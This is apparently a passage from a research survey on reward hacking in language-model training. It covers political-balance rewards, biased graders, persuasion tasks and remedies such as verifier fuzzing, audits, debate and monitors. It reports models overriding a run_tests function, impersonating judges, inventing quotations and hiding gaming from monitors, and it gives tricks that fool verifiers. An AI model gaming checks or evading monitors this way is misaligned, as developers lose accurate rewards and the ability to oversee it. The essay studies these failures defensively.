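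The other half ask the model to tell the user about a topic. For each topic, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro write two reference responses, called anchors, one with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. A sentiment judge scores the model's response from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), with 3 as balanced. It also scores helpfulness from 0 to 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro serves as both judges.

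The researchers convert the scores into rewards as follows:

| What the judge's score determines | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on "how good or bad" prompts | −4 | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Balance factor on "tell me about" prompts | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Helpfulness factor on "tell me about" prompts | 0 | 1 | 3 | – | – | – |

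On the "tell me about" prompts, the reward is the product of the two factors. A balanced and substantive response earns 4 × 3 = 12, while a balanced list of facts with no assessment earns 4 × 0 = 0. If the researchers had added the factors, that list would have earned 4, as much as a substantive but strongly slanted response.

The judge's instructions describe two ways to look balanced without being useful. One is "encyclopedia prose", which is too short and generic to contain any detectable bias. The other is "verdict avoidance", in which a long response lists facts about both sides but never weighs them. Fence-sitting can still score higher than taking a side. A balanced response with some substance and an empty conclusion scores 4 × 1 = 4, while a substantive response with a strong slant scores 1 × 3 = 3.

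Phan and colleagues say that rewarding only balance or only helpfulness pushes the model towards a shortcut. If only balance is rewarded, the model hedges, refuses or presents both sides without answering. If only helpfulness is rewarded, it argues uncritically for whichever side the prompt names. Their main results come from training with both rewards, so those results do not show how large either effect would be.

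Their measurements of released models do show that higher balance can accompany lower helpfulness. Claude 3 Opus had the highest balance score of any released model tested without extra instructions, 48.6%, and the lowest helpfulness score, 24.4%. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, its balance score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. A reward for balance alone would have favoured both Claude 3 Opus and the added instructions, although these measurements did not come from training runs.

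The researchers tested PCT on 50 pairs of opposed topics, such as socialism and capitalism, with GPT-5.5 as the judge instead of Gemini. PCT raised Qwen's balance score from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, above every released model they tested. On Anthropic's paired requests, Qwen's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%.

The policy's balance score rose by 39 points with Gemini, its training judge, 41 with GPT-5.5, 37 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A trick that worked only on Gemini should have raised Gemini's scores more than the other judges' scores, so these results are good evidence that the policy did not learn one. They are weaker evidence against faults that all four judges share, because the judges used the same list of manipulation techniques and the same definition of helpfulness.

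The helpfulness measure can also hide unequal treatment. It averages the scores of individual responses, so a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50%, the same as a model that gave both sides half an answer. The sentiment judge used in testing is given both responses together and should detect the difference, which is another reason to report the two scores side by side.

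The results fit the structural argument well. The failures that Phan and colleagues describe are the ones each reward encourages, and a reward that measured both qualities improved both, even though all the content was political. A single-judge run with published figures would strengthen the argument.

### Leanings in the grader

A political leaning in the grader might still be a problem of its own. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence that a reward model can acquire such a leaning without anyone intending it. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

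The researchers then trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three model sizes and four datasets, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia, and removed the small amount of political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, left-leaning statements still scored higher on average. The left lean was clear on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxation both kinds of reward model scored right-leaning statements higher.

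Fulay and colleagues could not establish the cause. Patterns of wording might explain the result for one of the four datasets, but not for the others. Some political statements also contain factual claims, so accuracy might account for part of the gap on a topic such as climate change. The researchers did not train a policy with these reward models, so the results show a leaning in the reward models but not whether a policy would learn it.

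Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, traced a gender bias rather than a political one from the labels to the trained model. The model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers altered a growing share of the preference labels to favour the stereotypical job. They then trained reward models on these labels, used those models to pick the best response to each prompt from a fixed set, and trained language models to imitate the chosen responses.

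With ordinary neural reward models, more bias in the labels led to more stereotypical recommendations, and the bias carried over to film recommendations. With a rubric-based reward, the share of stereotypical recommendations barely changed. The rubric had an item for treating people differently because of their demographic group, but no item recorded which group benefited, so the reward model had little means of learning the stereotype. The experiment used imitation of selected responses rather than reinforcement learning, and Gaebler and colleagues leave open what stronger optimization would do.

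A bias can spread even when the graders do not favour it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a starting model to write good responses that mentioned "AI" and poor ones that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It usually ranked those with "AI" higher because they were better, but the rankings did not record that reason. GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself, since in a separate test with similar content it chose the version without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

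The reward model trained on these rankings learned to give higher scores for the word "AI" as well as for quality. Reinforcement learning with PPO then raised the share of responses that mentioned the word from 19.4% to 100%. Training directly on the preference pairs had the same effect.

The researchers also tried nine other biases, using best-of-n sampling instead of further training. Three were forms of propaganda (populism, sexism and militarism), three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike, and three were goals such as self-preservation. All nine became more common as the number of samples grew. In the earlier experiment, the word "AI" also became more common with four outside reward models that did not favour it. It did not become more common when the responses with and without it were about equally good.

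Selecting for quality alone can increase the share of biased responses. Suppose half of a model's responses are biased and every biased response is better than every unbiased one. The best of four responses will then be biased unless all four are unbiased. The chance of that is 1 in 16, so selection raises the biased share from 50% to about 94%. In one of the experiments, the share rose from 45.4% with one sample to 81.6% with four and 97.2% with sixteen. The increase was slower than in the calculation because some unbiased responses were better than biased ones.

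Political slogans and brand names spread in the same way here, which supports the structural view. But Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality into the starting model, and they say whether such links arise in ordinary training remains an open question.

### Sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison, using one procedure for sales pitches, election messages and social-media posts. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote messages about real products, candidates and news events. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two messages at a time.

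Neither training method was reinforcement learning in the sense used here. In rejection fine-tuning, the researchers discarded the less popular message and trained the model to imitate the more popular one. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what audience members thought of the messages. Losing messages never received a negative advantage. The audience's choice still acted as a verifier, because it determined which of the model's own messages the model learned from.

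GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. The table shows the results of rejection fine-tuning. A gain of 5 points in audience preference means the audience chose the trained model's message over the untrained model's 55% of the time.

| Task | Gain in audience preference, in points | Harm measured | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen 0.1, Llama 6.3 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9%, 1.4% | 2.3%, 2.4% |
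| Elections | Qwen 2.4, Llama 4.2 | Disinformation | 5.7%, 7.0% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Elections | As above | Populist rhetoric | 26.7%, 30.0% | 23.0%, 24.5% |
| Social media | Qwen 5.4, Llama 2.8 | Disinformation | 1.7%, 4.0% | 7.8%, 6.6% |
| Social media | As above | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6%, 1.7% | 1.0%, 1.2% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons, across all three tasks, and election messages did not stand out. The biggest relative increase and the only decrease were both in social media disinformation. The contrast was sharper with text feedback, where Qwen's rate rose to 4.8% and Llama's fell to 5.5%.

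The failures also involve claims the audience couldn't check, since the simulated customers saw the pitches but not the original product descriptions. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the description never mentioned the material. The customers couldn't look up the material, so they had no reason to penalise the claim. Human participants also preferred the pitches of a Llama model trained with text feedback to those of the untrained model in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%.

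Some of the changes are small. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by more than half, but only from about 9 to 14 pitches per thousand, and its sales hardly improved. The tasks also differ in their source material and the harms El and Zou looked for, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the three fields by danger. The results still show that optimizing for an audience's approval can increase misconduct outside politics.

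### What politics does change

These experiments support the structural account, but the rival view is partly right, because politics makes some verifier errors harder to find and gives people more reason to choose a particular verifier.

When a coding test accepts a faulty program, an auditor can usually show the fault by running the program on another input. A political answer often has no equivalent test. Its factual claims may be checkable, but choosing which facts to include is partly a judgment about what matters. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Audits of accepted responses work less well when two careful auditors would label the same response differently.

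Adding more graders may not help either. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 10% of slanted responses. If their errors are independent, all three will pass only 0.1% of them. If the errors come from a shared leaning, all three could pass nearly 10%, and their agreement would look reassuring. The three preference-trained reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested came from different developers and training data, yet all leaned the same way. Judges in other fields can share errors too, but medicine and programming offer more outside evidence to expose them.

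The owner of a political verifier also has an unusual amount to gain from choosing its standard. A company, a campaign or a government may benefit from its own definition of balance, while nobody would gain much from redefining checkmate. Developers currently write their own definitions and often use their own models as graders. This does not prove bad faith, and two competitors scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own models on Anthropic's test.

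Gaebler and colleagues show how directly an owner could use this freedom. Their rubric scored liberal and conservative arguments as separate items, so they could raise the weight on one and lower it on the other. Changing the weights in this way made three models' answers more conservative, even on political topics left out of training. By varying the weights, they could move two of the models at least as far in either direction as any existing model in their comparison.

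That result is not reward hacking, because the models made the political shift that the researchers wanted and rewarded. An observer might object strongly to the resulting model, but the objection would be to the standard, not to how the model met it. The empty answers about guns are different because they would disappoint a developer who wanted two good arguments. A rough test is whether the verifier's owner would still want to reward a high-scoring response after reading it and learning why it scored well. If not, the response is an accepted error. If the owner would still reward it but other people object, the verifier is correctly applying a contested standard.

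The election messages include both errors that the verifier accepts and rhetoric that a campaign might want. El and Zou had instructed the models to remain truthful, so an invented fact is an error even when it wins votes. They also count populist rhetoric as a harm, but a populist message need not contain anything false.

PCT's anchors show how the two problems can look identical during training. Phan and colleagues warn that if the left and right anchors are not equally slanted, the model will learn the wrong midpoint as balance. Suppose slant runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the anchors for some topic sit at −8 and +4. A response halfway between them, at −2, earns the highest balance score. That response is an accepted error if the developers believed the anchors were symmetrical, but it meets their standard if they knew about the difference and consider −2 fair. The responses,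 rewards and updates are the same in both cases, and a more accurate judge would only bring the model closer to −2.

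## What reduces gaming, and what each remedy needs

Developers can try to reduce gaming by improving the verifier, adding information about correctness from other sources, or limiting how far training moves the policy. Every remedy relies on an assumption about the verifier's errors, and researchers have usually tested each remedy against only one kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found just seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning itself, each on one task or a few models.

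### Finding faults before training

Software testers often look for bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of odd or malformed inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies this method to verifiers. A program takes tasks with known answers and generates responses that contain typical tricks, such as giving the right number early and a different one at the end. Because the program builds each response, it can label the response right or wrong in advance. It then runs the verifier and a stricter one on the same responses, and developers inspect every response that the original accepts but the stricter one rejects.

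Ray wrote deliberately careless verifiers for mathematics, for code and for tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software. They accepted 83%, 56% and 87% of the wrong responses respectively, while the strict versions accepted none. Adding the missing checks one at a time showed which of them mattered:

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted after each step |
|---|---|
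| Mathematics | 100 of 120 when the right number could appear anywhere; 28 after requiring a marked final answer; still 28 after checking for contradictions; 0 after comparing numbers more exactly |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 when the request only needed the right fields; 374 after checking the tool's name; 187 after checking the values; 124 after rejecting extra fields; 62 after rejecting duplicates; 0 after requiring the exact format |
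| Code | 55 of 100 when printing the expected output was enough; 26 after requiring the function to return it; 0 after adding hidden tests |

Ray's tests of open-source checkers show that a low error rate can be misleading. One checker accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them. Math-Verify, a checker for mathematics, accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten mentioned the right number without marking it as the final answer, so a developer who cares only about the number might consider them correct. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong responses and all 40 correct ones. However, it could read only 76% of the responses, compared with 90% for Math-Verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats Ray didn't include.

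Ray also ran a simple search whose only feedback was the reward. It fooled the careless mathematics verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. The search chose from a fixed set of prepared responses, and Ray did not train a language model, so the result doesn't show how quickly a policy would find the same faults.

Fuzzing can reveal only the faults that its list of tricks covers. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the policy fooled its checker with a single opening brace, which few developers would have thought to try.

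### Repairing tests and judges

Developers who know where the faults are can often remove much of the problem by fixing a few of them. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites in Zhang's experiment removes about half of the false positives. In another study they describe, better-protected graders for agents cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

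Repairing a verifier helps most when the policy can exploit the fault. Zhang's weak MBPP tests hardly affected what the model learned, so replacing them helped little. Renaming the objects in the train puzzles blocked a shortcut that worked on every puzzle.

Judges are harder to repair because nobody can list everything that might fool them. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, researchers searched for short strings that a judge wrongly accepted, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten runs of GRPO, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two datasets. But when the researchers searched again, they found new strings that the repaired judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time.

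### When a correction moves the problem

Fixing one fault can also make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model. To discourage long answers, they subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with four runs each at λ = 0, 4 and 8.

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy's expressed confidence in its answers also rose. Its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but did not change on multiple-choice questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

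Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to training pressure shifting from length, once it no longer earns reward, to other features that the reward model scores highly, such as confidence. A simpler possibility is that hedges and explanations take up space, so a length penalty discourages them directly. Either way, a developer who checked only the length would have concluded that the correction worked.

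Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses doesn't solve this. Suppose developers rescore a thousand existing responses and find that length no longer affects the score. A policy trained against the corrected model will write new responses, which may differ from those thousand in unmeasured ways. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias or overcorrected, even if the developers know every response's true quality.

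They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with the evidence needed to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend starting from at least two different policies, optimizing each against the corrected reward, and measuring several features of the new responses as well as their correctness. This takes more work than rescoring old responses, and it requires a way to measure correctness that doesn't depend on the reward model.

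### Auditing accepted responses

The impossibility results of Moya and colleagues imply that no method can guarantee to reduce accepted errors without also reducing correct responses if it uses only the verifier's scores. Their remedy adds audits, which establish whether particular accepted responses are really correct. One round works as follows:

1. The policy writes responses and the verifier scores them as usual.
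2. An auditor labels some of the accepted responses as correct or as accepted errors.
3. The software computes g, the direction in parameter space that raises the acceptance rate fastest. Ordinary training moves the policy in this direction.
4. It computes h, the direction that raises the probability of the audited errors fastest.
5. It removes from h any part that lies along g. The remainder, h⊥, is at right angles to g.
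6. It moves the parameters in the direction g − λh⊥, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

Simply moving against h can also make correct responses less likely, because they may have a lot in common with accepted errors. Step 5 is meant to prevent this. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the acceptance rate is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of an accepted error. A small move at right angles to g leaves that sum unchanged, so any probability the correction removes from accepted errors goes to correct responses. In a simulated task, the correction without step 5 at first reduced the probability of both correct responses and accepted errors.

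If the audits cover all the errors, their probability falls when

λ‖h⊥‖² > g · h.

The left side is the correction's downward push on the errors, and the right side is the upward push from ordinary training. If the policy never writes a correct response, g and h are the same, so h⊥ is zero and the correction has no effect. Audits can therefore shift a policy towards correct responses it already writes sometimes, but they can't give it an ability it lacks.

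Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit-replacement task, where a model trained with ordinary GRPO was correct on only 2.2% of test prompts. Auditing every accepted response raised this to 97.2%, and auditing each one with a probability of one quarter still raised it to 95.2%.

These results depend on accurate labels. The theorem also assumes that the audited errors include every error the policy writes, although partial audits can work if reducing the audited errors also reduces the rest. That was likely in the digit task, because the model could produce accepted errors through a single habit, copying the hint. If each programming task has its own bug, auditing some tasks may reveal little about the others.

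Auditing a large training run may also require a lot of labeling. DeepSeek scored about 5.3 million responses in its R1-Zero run. If the verifier had accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those would have required about 660,000 labels. A program with more thorough tests might supply that many, but experts could not easily do the same for medical advice.

Using an exact verifier on some training steps is another way to add outside information. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic experiments. When they used the exact verifier on every tenth step, progress that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the word that triggered the faulty verifier.

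### Second opinions

A cheaper option is to train several reward models separately and use their average or lowest score as the reward. A response that exploits a fault in one model then gains less. In 2024, Coste and colleagues reported that such ensembles help mitigate overoptimization. In *Helping or Herding?*, published the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

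Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that the nine were worth only about two independent votes.

Debate instead gives the judge an argument against the response. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge provides the reward. The researchers trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to play two roles. As the generator, the model solved a mathematics problem, and as the critic, it argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker Gemini model read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used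 them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its responses contained them by the time training was 30% complete. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
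|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than the stability. Developers who have no correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that stays near its peak is more useful to them than one whose accuracy peaks and then falls. But some of the stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the generator.

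Another experiment suggests that the arguments themselves helped. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, debate protected it less well. Letting the generator reply to the critic made the judge more reliable again and brought accuracy close to that of debate with the ordinary judge.

The critic can game the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards wordy arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues think that, without restrictions on the players, debate training will probably lead them to game the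 judge.

Other studies also find that debate depends on the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues its case without an opponent. Debate did better than consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of capability. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) studied a related game between a prover and an estimator. The agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or gave it no useful information.

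Debate can direct the judge's attention to a particular step, but it adds no new labels, and the judge still has to work out whether the criticism is right. The judge can often do this in mathematics, but it may be much harder for a long report or a question of values.

Developers can also have another model monitor the policy's written reasoning for signs of gaming. But if the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward, the policy may learn to keep those signs out of its reasoning while it continues gaming.

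### Limits on optimization

Gaming often grows as training moves the policy further from its starting point. The simplest remedy is early stopping, in which developers try to end training before gaming does much damage, but this requires a measure of correctness other than the reward. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, so developers don't have to decide when to stop, but they still have to choose the penalty's strength.

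KL penalties can fail when the reward occasionally contains enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso made this point in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), about errors with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose most responses score about 1, but a reward model gives 10,000 to a certain piece of nonsense that the reference model writes once in 100 million attempts. If the policy writes it 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 100. The KL divergence, meanwhile, is only

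0.01 · log(0.01/0.00000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99) ≈ 0.13.

The penalty would have to be about 780 points per unit of KL divergence to cancel the reward gained from this change, and a penalty that strong would also prevent most useful learning. The change raises the average reward even if the other 99% of responses don't improve. Rewards of 0 or 1 prevent this failure because no response can score 10,000, but the policy can still move towards ordinary errors that the verifier accepts.

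Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, limit something else. They argue that gaming often exploits sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in a response greatly changes its score. Adding a few brackets to a wrong answer hardly changes its quality, for example, so if the brackets raise the score sharply, the judge is probably mistaken. Their method maximizes

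J(θ) − γ‖∇J(θ)‖²,

where J is the expected reward and γ sets the strength of the limit. The second term is large where small changes in the parameters would greatly change the reward, so training tends to settle in flatter regions. The software estimates its effect by computing the gradient a second time at slightly shifted parameters. In one set-up, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which mattered little because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

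The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, using either a rule-based reward or a small judge that had access to the correct answer. The table shows accuracy on test problems:

| Limit | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
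| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a limit, the larger model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and tags, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but with the rule-based reward it lowered the smaller model's score by almost eight points. This helps explain why some developers have dropped KL penalties when they trust their rules. Gradient regularization gave the best result in every column, although only the smaller model's figures are averages over three runs.

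Gradient regularization assumes that errors are sharp and that true quality changes gradually. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it could favour a region that is flat but wrong, though they did not see this in their experiments. A verifier that checks only the last two digits of an answer might create such a region, because it gives full marks to many different wrong answers. In a simulated task by Moya and colleagues, accepted errors became more common under gradient regularization. Like a KL penalty, the method does not use information about which accepted responses are correct.

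### Several interventions on one loophole

An experiment from December 2025 compared several remedies for the same loophole. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B for 200 steps of GRPO on about 1,000 programming problems. Each solution had to pass the tests in a function called run_tests, but the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentioned the function without explaining the loophole.

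Before training, the model gamed the tests, or tried to, in only 0.09% of its responses. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end, it gamed the tests on about 79% of evaluation problems, and on another 14% it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. EleutherAI's Qwen models had rarely learned to exploit planted weaknesses, but here the prompt named the function the model needed to replace, which probably made the loophole easier to find.

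The researchers then used different monitors to identify gaming. They either penalised the responses that a monitor flagged or discarded them before the update, with three runs for each combination:

| Monitor | Penalising flagged responses | Discarding flagged responses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | Almost no gaming | Gaming in 0.9% of responses |
| Linear probe of the model's activations | No gaming | Gaming took hold in one run |
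| Language-model judge | Still gave protection | Gaming took hold in two runs |

Discarding a response removes its reward, but it doesn't discourage the behavior that led to it. Even with the exact check, the model kept trying to replace the tests. A penalty discourages those attempts, but a mistaken penalty also discourages good code. The judge was right only about half the time during training, and the models trained with it learned noticeably less about programming.

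How well a monitor worked depended on more than its accuracy. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training but prevented gaming in all three penalty runs. When the researchers made the exact check wrong 10% of the time, it was still more accurate than the probe, but gaming took hold in one of three runs and averaged 15% across them. The probe may have detected earlier signs of gaming, but the experiment did not establish why it did better.

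The failed run shows how a penalty can be too small. A program that passed earned 3.5 points, including 0.5 for its format, while an honest failure earned 0.5. A detected hack also earned 0.5, but one that escaped detection earned 3.5. With 90% detection, gaming paid

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average, which is more than an honest failure. Lowering the reward for a detected hack to −0.5 would bring the average down to −0.1, but it would also make each false alarm more harmful.

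Prompts that permitted the exploit gave incomplete protection, and results varied greatly between runs. All these results come from one small model and one loophole. In the runs where the model learned to game the verifier, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points during training, and the model's responses showed possible signs of evasion, such as much greater length and misleading code comments.

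### Gaming as a problem of institutions

People also game the measures used to judge them, and institutions have long experience of dealing with it. One argument, made in August 2026, is that designers of reinforcement learning should borrow from that experience and build a system of checks that resembles a court, because patching loopholes one at a time sets human effort against optimization that keeps getting stronger.

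One proposal lets the model appeal if a task is impossible or the verifier is wrong. After each task, the model reports any gaming it did. The verifier keeps an archive of past tricks and searches for new ones. A more expensive verifier settles disagreements and audits some cases at random, and people decide the hardest cases. The proposal is openly speculative, but experiments have tested some of its parts.

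The right to appeal seems to work well for models too. GPT-5 cheated far less on Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks when it could stop and ask for help, although Claude Opus 4.1's behavior changed much less. These tests used models that had already been trained. If the option were available during training, a model might learn to appeal whenever a task is hard.

The proposal addresses this by making the model state the probability that its appeal will succeed, and penalising the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If 30% of such appeals succeed, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.3 and 0.57 for stating 0.9. This rewards the model for accurately predicting the reviewer's decision, whether or not that decision is correct.

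Random audits carry over imperfectly from law enforcement to GRPO. A government that catches few offenders can compensate by raising the fine. In GRPO, a larger penalty soon stops helping, because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the penalty also raises. No response in a group of eight can have an advantage below about −2.65, however large its penalty. Suppose four of the eight pass, one of them by a trick. The trick gets an advantage of +1 if it goes undetected and at worst −2.65 if an audit catches it. On average, training still reinforces the trick unless audits catch it more than about 27% of the time. Versions of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation don't have this limit.

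During training, a penalty changes the policy only when the policy receives it, whereas fines also deter people who have never paid one. A warning in the prompt can still have some effect of its own, as it did in Roth and colleagues' games.

Secrecy is another remedy that works less well here than in schools, where teachers hide exam questions so that students have to learn the whole subject. A policy can learn about hidden tests without reading them, because every reward carries some information about what the tests accept. Ray's search found exploits quickly using only that information. Changing the tests during training should help more than hiding them, as long as the new tests don't share the old ones' blind spots.

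Institutions also rely on most people being reluctant to cheat even when they could get away with it. Training can weaken any such reluctance in a model, because each undetected trick makes similar behaviour more likely. In the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, learning to exploit tests also led to other kinds of misconduct, so a trick that developers overlook may change how the model behaves elsewhere.

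Unlike courts and employers, developers who discover gaming can restore an earlier version of the policy, repair the verifier and train again, as Anthropic did when it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training.
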